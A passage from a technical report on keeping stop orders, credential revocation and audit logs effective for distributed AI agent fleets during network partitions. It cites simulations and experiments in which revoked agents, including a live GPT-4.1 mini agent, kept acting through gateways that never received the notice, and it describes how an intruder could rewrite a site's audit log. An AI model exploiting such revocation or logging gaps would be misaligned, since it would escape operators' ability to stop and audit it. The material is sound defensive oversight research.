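But the simulator contains the same rules as the formulas. It lets an agent make 100 calls in each of 60 ticks, and 100 × 60 is 6,000. The scenario has no randomness, so all ten runs give the same result. The match can show that the program has no arithmetic error, but it is not evidence about real agents or networks. The factor of 120 follows from the settings, and with a budget of 500 calls it would be 12. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) nevertheless cites the figure as a quantitative demonstration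 that time limits fail at the speed of agents, although the formula alone supports the claim that speed matters.

Parakhin's other two scenarios include some randomness and are more informative. In a simulated bank with ten slow agents, the time limit allowed 29.9 unauthorized calls on average and the budget allowed 32.3, so the budget was no better. In the third scenario, the budget allowed 16 calls and the time limit about 2,951. But the credentials in that test lasted 3,000 ticks and the simulation ran for only 300, so none of them could expire.

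The advantage of a budget is that it works without a clock, so neither a pause in the program nor a jump in the clock changes how many calls are left. But a budget does not limit when the calls happen. An agent with ten calls left could use them a week after the stop order. An operator can combine a budget with a time limit, so that a permission ends after 50 calls or 30 seconds, whichever comes first.

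Something other than the agent, such as B's gateway, has to count the calls. If several gateways accept the same credential, they need a shared limit, which is harder to enforce. The number of calls also doesn't measure the damage. Parakhin points out that a compromised agent could choose the most harmful actions its budget allows, and deleting a production database may take only one call.

### Thirty seconds, five minutes or fifty calls

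In this version of the two-site example, B's agents renew their permissions at 12:00:00, just before the link fails. The stop order still comes at 12:01:00, and the link still returns at 12:10:00.

| Permission at B | B stops at | Calls after the stop order | Calls lost if nobody orders a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 12:10:00, when the order arrives | 21,600 | 0 |
| Five-minute lease | 12:05:00 | 9,600 | 12,000 |
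| 50 calls per agent | 12:00:50 | 0 | 22,000 |
| Heartbeats from A, 40 seconds | 12:00:40 | 0 | 22,400 |
| 30-second lease | 12:00:30 | 0 | 22,800 |

With the 30-second lease, no agent at B acts after the stop, but if nobody ordered one, B is idle for nine and a half of the ten minutes. The five-minute lease cuts that idle time by almost half but allows 9,600 late calls if a stop was ordered. Between those two settings, each second the lease runs past 12:01 adds 40 late calls if there was a stop and prevents 40 lost calls if there wasn't.

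The counts of zero depend on the operator taking a minute to give the order. If the order had come just after the link failed, the 30-second lease would have allowed 1,200 late calls and the five-minute lease 12,000.

The budget caps the total at 40 × 50 = 2,000 calls after the last renewal, however fast the agents work and whenever the order is given. At the normal speed of one call a second, the agents use up the budget before 12:01. At one call every ten seconds, each would have 44 calls left at the time of the order, allowing 1,760 late calls in total. At ten calls a second, they would use up the budget in five seconds, and B would then be idle until the link came back.

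### The trade-off in seconds

The 2002 theorem treats a partition as either present or absent. Lee, Bateni and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying and Generalizing the CAP Theorem*, replace this with measured delays. They call their result the CAL theorem, for consistency, availability and latency.

All three are lengths of time. Unavailability, A, is the longest time between a user's request and the moment the machine handles it. Inconsistency, C, is how long a machine's view may lag behind a write made elsewhere. Apparent latency, L, is the longest time between a write on one machine and the update's arrival on another, with each time read from the local clock. L includes network delay, computing time and any difference between the clocks because the receiving machine cannot distinguish between them, so a one-second clock error has the same effect as one more second of network delay.

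For machine i, the theorem states that in the worst case

A_i = max(O_i, max over all j of (L_ij − C_ij)),

where j runs over the machines that send updates to i, and O_i is the time i needs to make sure that it handles events in the right order. With two sites and an O of zero, this becomes

A = max(0, L − C).

An update might normally take 0.2 seconds to get from A to B. If B's gateway must never use an old stop order, C is zero and every check takes up to 0.2 seconds. If the operator accepts a view 30 seconds old, B answers at once.

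When the link fails, an order written just after 12:00:00 arrives at 12:10:00, so L is 600 seconds. With a tolerance of 30 seconds, A, the time a check at B may have to wait, is 570 seconds. If 40 agents each make one call a second, they lose 22,800 calls, the same number as with the 30-second lease. A tolerance of five minutes reduces A to 300 seconds and the loss to 12,000 calls. The length of a lease is therefore the amount of inconsistency the operator has agreed to accept. To keep B working through the whole partition, the operator would have to accept 600 seconds of inconsistency.

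If the partition never ends, L is infinite, and A or C must be infinite too. The CAP theorem is this limiting case. Lee and colleagues built two versions of their system to show the tradeoff. One keeps inconsistency below a fixed limit and lets users wait as long as necessary, while the other limits the wait and lets inconsistency grow. In their example, a bank whose cash machine has lost its connection can refuse withdrawals or pay out based on an old balance. They regard this as a business decision that the bank can't avoid by technical means.

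An agent's lease is an example of the first version. It keeps B's view from getting older than the limit the operator chose, and B becomes unavailable whenever a partition lasts longer than the lease.

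## Credential revocation

A revocation ends a permission before the time set in its lease, so it depends on a message. In the terms of the 2002 theorem, the revocation is a write to a shared list of withdrawn credentials, and every gateway that stores permissions holds a replica of that list. This is true even if the designers never built a list, because a gateway that accepts a token for five minutes after its last check is in effect reading a copy that may be five minutes old.

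### Why granting is easier than revoking

To grant a permission, an issuer (the server that hands out credentials) signs a credential and gives it to the agent. The agent needs the credential to do its work, so it presents it to the gateway itself. B's gateway can check the signature with the issuer's public key even while the link to A is down. The issuer has to deliver a revocation by another route, because a thief with a stolen key will not show the gateway a notice that the key is void.

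A valid signature permanently proves that a credential was granted, but a disconnected gateway can't prove that it hasn't been revoked since. If revocation is permanent, the gateway can act on a revocation notice when it arrives without consulting anyone.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for connecting agents across organizations, treats restoring a suspended credential and issuing a new one as different operations. If an operator restores a credential, gateways must determine whether the suspension or the restoration came later. Issuing a new credential avoids this problem, so it is usually the better way to correct a mistaken revocation. *OpenAgenet* also calls for every status check to include its source, the time of observation and how fresh it is. The time matters during a partition, when a credential observed to be valid at 11:59:58 may no longer be valid.

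### Pushing notices or asking the issuer

An issuer can notify every gateway when it revokes a credential, or each gateway can query the issuer whenever an agent presents a credential. Suppose the issuer is at site A and the link to site B fails at 12:00. At 12:01, the operator revokes the credential of one of B's 40 agents.

If the issuer pushes the revocation notice, the notice is lost, and the revoked agent makes 540 more calls by 12:10 while the other 39 agents continue normally. If B's gateway instead queries the issuer about each call, it gets no response from 12:00 onwards. If it then fails open, the revoked agent still makes the 540 calls. If it fails closed, it blocks those calls, but it also blocks 39 × 600 = 23,400 calls from agents whose credentials are still valid, because it can't check which credential was revoked while it is cut off.

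Checking a credential with the issuer has an advantage over waiting for revocation notices, because a missing reply alerts the gateway to a problem. A gateway that only waits for notices cannot distinguish a partition from a period without revocations, so it can fail closed only if the issuer also sends regular heartbeats.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, compared these methods in a simulation with 1,000 gateways, in which an operator's notices failed to reach 20% of them. Plain push reached the other 80%. Checking at every use took 600 messages per gateway, and failing closed blocked 20% of legitimate work. Gateways that polled a signed log every ten seconds all received the revocation, using about 6 messages each. However, they admitted about 50 calls per gateway before it arrived. Push with a separate repair route, through which gateways could get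 missed notices from their peers or from a log, reduced this to 0.9 calls per gateway, using 8 messages each.

The percentages for push and for failing closed largely follow from the simulation's settings. The repair result is more useful, but it depends on the repair route staying open, and a partition that cuts all of B's links would close that route too. When the operator's notices failed for half the gateways, repair rose to 9.5 messages per gateway, above the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set beforehand.

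Existing standards leave the choice to whoever runs the service. OAuth is a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. Liu and colleagues note that under its revocation specification, a revocation may reach some servers later than others, and that immediate revocation depends on how services check tokens. A proposed addition, Global Token Revocation, distinguishes a successful request from a completed revocation, but its completion notice confirms revocation only on the issuer's side.

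Commercial controls can have the same gap. Okta, an identity-management company, describes the "kill switch" in its product for AI agents as a manual procedure. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, but those it already holds stay valid until they expire, unless the administrator revokes them explicitly. An agent with a new one-hour token could therefore make 3,600 more calls at one per second, even if the network is working normally.

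### What browsers did when the check failed

Browser makers faced this choice long before developers of AI agents did. A secure website presents a certificate that ties the site's name to a public key. If someone steals the matching private key, the certificate authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but notice of the revocation then has to reach every browser. For years, browsers queried the authority directly, often through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

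When a revocation check got no answer, browsers accepted the certificate anyway. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by a Chrome developer, explains why. Hotel Wi-Fi networks often block the certificate authority's servers until the guest logs in, and other checks fail at random. If browsers refused every certificate they could not check, an attacker could also take down many websites by overwhelming one authority's servers.

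But failing open made the check nearly useless. An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to exploit a stolen website key, and can usually block the revocation check as well. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares such a check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". The check works most of the time but fails during an attack, because the attacker causes the partition. The checks were also slow, with a median of about 300 milliseconds and a mean of nearly a second. Even a successful check could return a signed answer several days old.

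Chrome's alternative, announced in 2012, was to push a list of revoked certificates to browsers through its update system. An attacker then had to block updates continuously from the moment of revocation, instead of only during the attack. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, calls these lists the browser's main way to block certificates quickly in an emergency. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, recent lists held only about 35,000 of the four million revoked certificates, or around 1%.

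Mozilla's system, CRLite, compresses all the revocations into about 300 kilobytes of downloads a day. Firefox has used it on desktop computers since version 137. Firefox stores the list locally, updates it every 12 hours and checks it for every new connection. The median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as CRLite took over most checks, because those checks no longer had to wait for a server. Mozilla then scheduled Firefox to stop using OCSP to check ordinary certificates in version 142.

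The servers that answered the old checks were closing too. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit certificate authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, says the main reason was privacy, because each query told the authority which website someone at a given IP address was visiting. At its peak, the service handled about 340 billion requests a month.

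An approach called Must-Staple tried to deliver revocation status to browsers reliably. The website had to attach a recent signed statement that its certificate was still good, and a browser would refuse the certificate without one. Few sites adopted it, and Let's Encrypt stopped accepting requests for such certificates in May 2025. Short lifetimes achieve much the same effect more simply. In *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, McPherrin (2026) announced certificates that last 160 hours and explained that revocation is too unreliable to protect everyone who depends on a certificate.

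These certificates are optional. According to Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, the default lifetime is still 90 days. Let's Encrypt plans a maximum of 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029.

An issuer can also be slow to send the notice. Under industry rules, an authority should revoke a faulty certificate within 24 hours and must do so within five days, though short-lived certificates are exempt. SHECA's *Delayed revocation of TLS certificates affected by bug #1993357* (2025) records a certificate authority that missed its deadline of 13 October 2025 and asked for eight more days.

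Browser makers chose availability and limit the damage with pushed revocation lists and shorter certificate lifetimes. A fleet operator shouldn't copy their time limits, because an agent making one call a second can make 43,200 calls in the 12 hours between updates to Firefox's revocation list. But an operator has options that browser makers don't, because a fleet may have only eight gateways and the operator controls them all. The issuer can request confirmation of each revocation from every gateway, and the operator can decide which gateways fail closed.

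A check that fails open is also more useful for a fleet than it was for browsers. ImperialViolet makes an exception for signed programs that arrive by email, because the sender usually can't block the recipient's revocation check. A thief who uses a stolen agent key from far away usually can't block the check either, so it will stop that thief except during an accidental partition. It gives little protection against an intruder inside site B who can cut the link.

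### Where the gateway stands

If every action passes through a gateway, a revocation doesn't have to reach the agent at all. The agent can keep trying, and the gateway will refuse. Only one of the connections in the system then decides whether a revoked credential still works:

| Broken connection | Effect on a revoked credential |
|---|---|
| Issuer to agent | None, because the gateway has the notice and refuses the call |
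| Agent to gateway | The agent cannot make a call |
| Gateway to tool | No new call reaches the tool, though one already sent may still take effect |
| Issuer to gateway | The gateway may keep accepting it |

The operator can choose where to put that vulnerable connection. Suppose B's agents pay invoices through a service at A. If the gateway and the issuer are also at A, a revocation takes effect within a fraction of a second, whatever happens to the link. During a partition, B's agents can't make payments because they can't reach the gateway, but they couldn't have reached the payment service anyway. A gateway at A therefore doesn't reduce the availability of a tool that is also at A.

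If a tool is at B, a gateway at A would make B's agents send each request across the link and back, and would stop them whenever the link failed. A gateway at B would keep them working, but it has to receive the notice from A. A sensible default is to put the gateway beside the tool and to host the most dangerous tools near the issuer.

This reasoning fails if the agent holds the key to a payment service, because a thief with a copy can bypass the gateway. Zhou and Zhang describe designs in which an intermediary keeps the service credentials and makes requests for the agent, which never receives a reusable key. This leaves less to steal and lets the operator withdraw access at the intermediary.

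### Six stages between the order and its effect

In larger systems, notices often reach gateways through an intermediate server, so an issuer can get a confirmation although some gateways have received nothing. Liu and colleagues divide the path into six stages:

| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has stored a signed notice in its queue |
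| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving server has verified and stored the notice |
| C4 | Every assigned gateway has installed the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect through any of those gateways during a set period |

For a permission e, the gateways G(e) that may accept it, and an observation period W, the revocation is complete only if

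C0(e) and, for every gateway g in G(e), C4(g, e) and C5(g, e, W).

The formula omits stages C1 to C3 because they show progress but don't prove enforcement. The paper compares two runs that are identical up to C3. In one, all gateways install the refusal. In the other, the last handoff to one gateway fails, and a forbidden call gets through. A monitor that receives evidence only up to C3 must give the same verdict on both, so it cannot reliably tell success from failure. More evidence would solve the problem, as would an added assumption, such as that gateways fail closed when they lose contact.

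The researchers then created the second situation on 16 hosts in Amazon's cloud. Eight were gateways, spread over three zones. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server), its database, two receiving servers (A and B), a file service, a database service, the program that made the calls, and a controller that caused the fault. Receiver A passed notices to gateways 1 to 4, and receiver B passed them to gateways 5 to 8.

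Each test round used the same 225 calls, 112 to the file service and 113 to the database. They stood in for calls that agents had made in MCPMark, a benchmark of tasks with real tools, but each did something harmless and easy to count, such as writing a file or adding a row. Of the 225 calls, 113 went through receiver A's gateways and 112 went through receiver B's.

To create the fault, the controller added a network rule on receiver B that blocked only the receiver's traffic to its gateways' control ports. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the gateways could still take calls and pass them to the services. A real logout in Keycloak triggered the revocation, and Keycloak sent a signed notice to both receivers.

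With normal delivery, the gateways refused all 225 calls. With the handoff blocked, receiver B acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways admitted all 112 of their calls, and all 112 took effect. After the controller removed the block, all the gateways again refused every call. The results were the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separate set of 16 hosts.

The paper reports an admitted share of 49.78% (112 of 225). That number depends on the layout chosen for the experiment. If the fault had cut off only one of receiver B's gateways, the share would have been 28 of 225, or about 12%. As the paper states, the figure is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. The 60 identical rounds confirm that the setup is repeatable, not that it is typical. The experiment does establish that a real identity server can record a notice as delivered while half the gateways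 still accept the credential.

A console that shows "revoked" at C3 has, in the theorem's terms, confirmed a write that some replicas have not received. If it waits for C4 from every gateway, it shows "pending" until then, possibly for as long as a partition lasts. C5 covers calls that a gateway admitted before it installed the refusal. These calls may still take effect afterwards.

The notice may not be resent automatically. In another test, one receiver polled Keycloak and received its notice, and its gateway then refused every call. But Keycloak stops treating a pushed notice as pending once the receiver acknowledges it, so polling could not recover the notice stuck at receiver B. An operator therefore needs to trigger repairs when a gateway's receipt is missing, whatever the delivery system reports.

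The paper also includes a monitor that applies the full test. In an audit of eight prepared cases, only one of which was a completed revocation, a rule that stopped at C3 wrongly classified the other seven as complete. A rule that stopped at C4 made five such errors, for example when a receipt arrived after a forbidden action had already taken effect. The full monitor made no errors, which was expected because the researchers had designed the cases to test it.

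### The same fault with a live agent

The 225 calls followed a fixed list, whereas a real agent might stop or change its plan after a refusal. Liu and colleagues therefore ran MCPMark's own agent, with GPT-4.1 mini as its model, on ten file and database tasks. They revoked the agent's permission after its first tool call finished but before it received the result, then let it continue freely. Each task ran twice with the revocation notice delivered normally and twice with the receivers storing the notice but not passing it on.

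| | Normal delivery | Notice stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Calls admitted | 0 | 344 |
| Changes to files or data | 0 | 145 |

The agent made far fewer calls when the gateway refused them, often giving up after one or two. Refusals therefore stopped most of its activity as well as its effects. This also means the two totals cover different sets of calls, so a ratio of 344 to 31 has little meaning.

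The evidence is limited to one older model and ten tasks, and the agent completed only 4 of the 60 tasks in the whole experiment, including runs without any revocation. But an incompetent agent can still change data, and 145 changes after a revocation would be a serious incident in a real company.

### Work that outlives its token

Even when a revocation reaches every gateway, work the agent has already queued can still run. Suppose an agent reserves some goods and queues a message for a remote worker to complete the order. The operator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. The worker later picks up the message and buys the goods with its own credential.

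*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) traces delegated work back to its root, the original grant on which the later delegations depend. Its goal is "root-scoped quiescence", a state in which the withdrawn grant can no longer cause any new protected action, even through work the agent delegated, but other work may continue.

The protocol begins with a cut, a single step in which a central ledger retires the current version of the grant and freezes a list of the services involved and the messages in transit. After that, nobody can issue or extend permissions under the retired version. The cut doesn't stop work that already has permission, so each service must also install a fence, a rule that refuses any later request based on that version.

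The fence takes effect at a definite point in the service's own log. If the service accepted a request under the old grant before that point, it issues a receipt showing exactly what it accepted. Every message in transit must also be recorded as accepted, refused or expired. Otherwise, two services could each correctly report that they had no work left while a message was still in transit between them.

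A verifier combines the evidence and returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every fence is in place, and the evidence accounts for all work and messages under the old grant |
| Not quiescent | The evidence shows specific work that can still act, or an action that should not have happened |
| Indeterminate | Some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory |

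A timeout never turns either of the other verdicts into "quiescent". If the operator in the two-site example makes the cut at 12:01, B's services can't install their fences until the link returns at 12:10, so the operator can't get a "quiescent" verdict before then, or at all if the link never returns.

A "quiescent" certificate means that the grant can cause nothing more. B's services may still have accepted thousands of requests after the order, between 12:01 and 12:10, as long as each request now has its receipt.

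Zhu and Wang tested a small implementation on 17 cases. In the most useful comparison, a worker process had already scheduled an action before the operator intervened. In both cases where the operator only cancelled the task, the worker acknowledged the cancellation but the action still went through. It also went through after a cut without a fence. With a cut and a fence, the service refused the same action both times. All 17 cases had the expected result, but they ran locally with simulated services. They show that this design needs the fence to stop an action that is already scheduled. They don't show how many commercial services could install one.

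### Two proofs from indistinguishable situations

The protocol needs cooperation from each service. Zhu and Wang call a service opaque if it offers no list of pending work, no fence, no reliable expiry and no final receipt. They prove that no verifier can handle such a service both soundly and completely.

A verifier with only evidence from outside the service cannot distinguish a service with nothing pending from one holding a delayed request that will make a payment under the old grant. It must therefore give the same verdict in both cases, or the same odds of each verdict if it uses chance. Answering "quiescent" is wrong if the delayed request exists, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate", even though the verifier then fails to certify a service that has finished.

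Gilbert and Lynch's proof has the same structure, with two runs that look identical to the machine that has to answer. In the fleet, the two proofs apply to opposite ends of the link. In one, B's gateway cannot determine whether A has issued an order, and in the other, the operator at A cannot determine whether a service elsewhere still has work to do.

Gilbert and Lynch require the register to return a value, so "I don't know" does not count as an answer. Zhu and Wang allow that answer, so their verifier can always respond, but it cannot certify every case that deserves a certificate. An operator who needs a definite "yes" before restarting a payment system still has to wait.

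The causes also differ. Gilbert and Lynch's proof assumes a network that loses messages, whereas an opaque service stays opaque even on a perfect network. A partition usually ends without anyone redesigning the service, but an opaque service doesn't become easier to verify on its own. An operator can refuse to connect agents to opaque services, or require a fence in the contract, but no contract can keep a link from failing.

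### When the work has a second valid authorization

Revoking an agent and everything below it in the chain of delegation prevents leftover work, but it is too broad when several agents share a helper. Suppose a billing agent and a scheduling agent have each authorized the same database agent. If the operator withdraws the billing agent's delegation, the database agent should still be able to work for the scheduling agent.

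Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, represent delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted roots. An agent has authority if at least one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If reach(G) is the set of all such agents, withdrawing a delegation e should remove exactly

reach(G) \ reach(G without e),

the agents that had authority before and have none afterwards. Revoking anyone else is over-revocation, which stops legitimate work. Missing someone is under-revocation, which leaves an agent with access it should have lost.

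The researchers built 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph and replayed 1,960 withdrawals. Revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation revoked exactly the right agents in only 35.7% of cases. In 320 selected cases where a shared agent still had another valid authorization, this broad method always revoked the agent, while the path test always preserved it.

Both results follow from the definitions, and the researchers designed the workflows themselves. The numbers therefore show how many agents a simple rule can needlessly stop when workflows share helpers, but not how common shared agents are in companies. A rule that applies only within one organization stops too few agents. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached an agent in another organization.

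A partition can also hide the loss of an agent's last valid authorization. Suppose the operator at A withdraws the billing agent's delegation, while staff at B withdraw the scheduling agent's. Each site still has a record of the other delegation, so each concludes that the database agent keeps its authority. If the sites later exchange only their lists of agents to revoke, both lists are empty, and the database agent keeps working without valid authorization. If they exchange the withdrawn delegations and apply the path test again, they find the error as soon as the link returns.

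Liu, Yu and Jiang found the same error without a partition. They sampled sets of two to four delegations to the same agent in random graphs and calculated the effect of each withdrawal separately. In about 21% of cases, the combined result omitted at least one agent that should have lost its authority.

A cut-off site can therefore withdraw a particular delegation safely, but it can't safely conclude that an agent has no authority left, because another site may have granted it some. If the agent is preserved because it holds another authorization, Zhu and Wang require any task that began under the withdrawn grant to switch to that authorization in one indivisible step, after a fresh permission check and without widening what the task may do. A task that needed both authorizations from the start ends when either is withdrawn.

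Revoking too much is sometimes the right choice. If a thief has the database agent's key, the scheduling agent's delegation gives the thief another way in, so the operator should disable the database agent itself. Liu, Yu and Jiang accept this broader method for compromised keys. Operators therefore need separate controls for ending a delegation and disabling an agent, and should disable the agent when the cause is still unclear. At one call a second, ten minutes of unnecessary revocation would block up to 600 of the scheduling agent's calls, a small loss compared with the harm a stolen key could do.

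## Audit logs

When the link to site B returns, the operator will need the logs to find out what B's agents did during the partition and whether any of them used a revoked credential. B can keep writing log entries without hearing from A, so a log is easier to keep running during a partition than a stop order or a revocation list. However, an auditor at A cannot read B's entries while the link is down. By 12:10 B holds 24,000 entries, and the auditor cannot tell whether it holds that many or none.

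### Five demands on a log

A company that promises a "complete and tamper-proof" log is making several promises at once, and a partition affects them differently:

| Demand | What can defeat it on a working network | What a partition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Every action leaves an entry | A route to the tool that bypasses the recorder | Nothing, if the recorder is at the same site as the tool |
| Entries survive | A crash, a failed disk or a full buffer | B's new entries have no copy elsewhere |
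| Nobody alters them unnoticed | An intruder with write access | Nobody outside B can vouch for the new entries |
| All readers see one order | Sites that number their entries independently | The sites cannot agree on which entry comes next |
| A reader can tell that nothing is missing | Any machine whose entries have not arrived | A cannot rule out missing entries from B |

During a partition, the last two demands are therefore impossible to meet across the fleet, and survival and integrity are at greater risk.

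The first demand can fail without any network fault. Most agents log to a plain text file that a malicious tool can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, calls for logs that the agent systems themselves cannot tamper with. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) also rejects relying on an agent to log its own actions, because a bug or a compromised operator could leave an action unlogged. K-Veritas, the system the paper proposes, uses a hook to record each designated action automatically.

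*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) tested what happens when some actions bypass the central ledger that records them. Eighteen actions went through the ledger, and eight more reached the outside service with a credential that bypassed it. The ledger stayed consistent and anyone could reconstruct its history, but it contained none of the eight. An independent journal of effects had all 26, and a program that compared the two records flagged each missing action within 61 to 130 milliseconds. The scenario was scripted and ran locally, so other systems should not be expected to miss the same share of actions. Liu and colleagues also checked effects independently in their revocation tests, counting them in the file service and the database rather than relying on the gateways' answers.

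Such a comparison needs both records, so if the ledger were at A and the journal at B, a partition would delay the comparison until the link returned.

### Merging two site logs

Each site can keep its own log and number its own entries. When the link between two sites returns, their logs can be merged by union, like any set that only grows, because site and number together identify each entry.

The merged log contains every entry, but the entries may not form a single sequence. Suppose an orchestrator at A gives agent 52 at B a job just before the link fails. The two logs might include these seven entries:

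| Entry | Local clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 11:59:58 | The orchestrator at A sends the job |
| a2 | 12:01:00 | The operator at A orders a stop |
| a3 | 12:10:01 | A receives B's acknowledgement of the stop |
| b1 | 11:59:59 | Agent 52 receives the job |
| b2 | 12:00:40 | Agent 52 pays an invoice |
| b3 | 12:01:30 | Agent 52 pays a second invoice |
| b4 | 12:10:00 | B receives the stop order |

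In 1978 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order such events without relying on clocks. One event comes before another if it happened earlier at the same site, if it sent a message that the other received, or if a chain of such steps connects them. With an arrow for "comes before", the logs give

a1 → a2 → a3 and b1 → b2 → b3 → b4 within the sites,

a1 → b1, a2 → b4 and b4 → a3 between them.

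This is a partial order because it leaves some pairs unordered. No chain of arrows connects the stop order a2 with either payment. Four sequences of the seven entries are consistent with the arrows. In each, a1 comes first and b4 and a3 come last, but a2 can go before b1, between b1 and b2, between b2 and b3, or after b3.

An investigator can determine whether agent 52 disobeyed from the partial order alone. Since b3 → b4, the second payment happened before the stop order reached B. Determining whether the payment was late requires comparing clocks. The timestamps put it 30 seconds after the stop order, so it was late if the two clocks agree to within 30 seconds.

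*AEP* (2026), a design for communication between agents, also orders log entries by cause and effect and reserves physical time for network deadlines such as timeouts. Its signed entries form a graph that can branch and rejoin. K-Veritas doesn't force several agents into one sequence either. Each of its entries names the agent that acted, and an entry that records the start of a sub-agent also identifies the sub-agent, so a reader can work out which agent started which.

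Merging audit logs is harder when the agents belong to several companies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns this task to the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents.

### Why a single chain needs both sites

Many secure logs are hash chains. Each entry carries the hash of the one before it, so that

hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁),

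where eₙ is the nth entry and H is the hash function. The latest hash, called the head, fixes the whole history, because a change to any earlier entry changes every hash after it. An auditor with a trustworthy copy of the head can check a copy of the log from any source.

If the two sites share one chain and the link fails when the head is h₁₀₀, the next entries at A and B both build on h₁₀₀, so the chain splits into two branches. Attaching B's branch to the end of A's when the link returns would require recalculating the hashes in B's branch and signing its entries again. That would invalidate any receipts B had issued, and an auditor could hardly distinguish it from tampering.

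Sites A and B would have had to agree on entry 101 before either wrote it. In *Complete CALM*'s terms, two different entries at one position are answers with no common extension. The operator could let only A extend the chain, but then B could not log anything while the link was down.

If each site keeps its own hash chain, it can log entries during a partition without waiting for the other. After the partition, a joint entry containing the heads of both chains links them, and an auditor can then detect changes to earlier entries in either chain by checking them against the joint entry.

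An auditor who still wants a single sequence can get one afterwards by having a server at A number B's 24,000 entries as they arrive. Every reader then sees the entries in the same positions. B's calls from 12:00 will have higher numbers than calls A made at 12:01, which does no harm if readers know that the numbers give the order of arrival. The ordering of an audit log can usually wait because the log describes actions that have already happened, whereas a database that takes its commands from a log needs their order before it can execute them.

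### What an auditor at A can conclude

Numbering the entries lets an auditor detect gaps in the middle of a log, but not entries missing from the end. If B's entries 118,001 and 118,003 arrive, the auditor knows that 118,002 is missing. At 12:05, however, the auditor has everything up to entry 118,000 and can't tell from the numbers whether B's log continues.

B can reduce this uncertainty by sending a signed count every few seconds, even when its agents are idle. If the last count received is "118,000 entries at 12:00:00", the auditor can treat B's log as complete up to noon, provided that B's recorder is honest and sees every call. The fleet's record is then complete up to the earliest such time at any site. If one of fifty sites loses its link, the auditor can't treat the fleet's record as complete beyond the time of that site's last count.

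*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a method for deciding what an incomplete record supports. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a decision rule. A claim that every action followed a policy is then judged "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One authenticated violation contradicts the claim even if other records are missing, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action.

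An auditor might check the claim that no agent at either site made a payment after 12:01. At 12:05 the auditor cannot tell whether the claim is true. When entry b3 arrives, it contradicts the claim if the clocks are accurate enough, and the auditor need not wait for B's other entries. If no payment after 12:01 turned up, the auditor would still need an independent record, such as the payment service's own, before calling the claim supported.

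In a case that Zhao constructed for teaching, a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The mail gateway recorded the delivery of one message, but the approval server has no approval for it. That contradicts the claim only if the server's log is complete for the period. For another message, a storage migration destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so an auditor cannot determine whether anyone approved it. A partition can cause the same uncertainty temporarily. If a manager at A approves payments that agents make at B, an auditor at B who finds no approval cannot yet call the payment unauthorized, because the record may not have reached B.

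### Recording before the action or afterwards

A system can also require a log write to succeed before an operation runs. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker, a program that carries out operations for a coding agent. The broker writes an authorization record before each operation and a final record with the result afterwards. If the first write fails, the operation does not run. If the second fails, the broker reports an audit failure, but it can't undo the operation.

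If B's broker had to write each call to a log at A before allowing it, the auditor would see every action, but a ten-minute break in the link would block 24,000 calls. A few entries would have no known outcome, because each of the 40 agents could have a call under way when the link broke. Every call would also be slower when the link was working. If a message took 0.2 seconds each way, the agent would wait 0.4 seconds before it could act.

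With the log at B, the broker can still require an entry before each action, and the agents keep working. But if B's only log disk fails at 12:05, 12,000 entries that A never received are lost. A power cut can also destroy the newest entries unless the broker forces each one onto the disk before acting. *Names Are Not Objects* makes that step optional for its audit log and reports timings measured with it switched off.

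Forwarding can fail too, for example if a queue fills up and drops its oldest entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) notes that research has concentrated on making logs immutable, and focuses instead on whether a log stays complete and fast under real load. The backlog in the two-site example is small. An exported log entry in *CATP* (2026), a system for authorizing and auditing agents locally, takes 978 bytes, so 24,000 of them take about 23 megabytes. A fleet that stores full prompts and model outputs would need far more space.

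A second log machine at B protects against a failed disk and needs no link to A, but it doesn't protect against a fire or an intruder who controls the whole site.

### Signed chains, witnesses and trusted hardware

Suppose an intruder takes over B's log machine and its signing key at 12:08. A received B's latest head at noon, so the intruder cannot change anything older without A noticing later. But the intruder can cut the chain back to noon, replace the 19,200 entries since then with a more innocent version, and sign it. Every hash and signature in the new version will be valid.

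If n agents each make r calls a second, n × r × s entries are exposed, where s is the time in seconds since the last head left the site. On a working network s might be a second or two, but it keeps growing during a partition.

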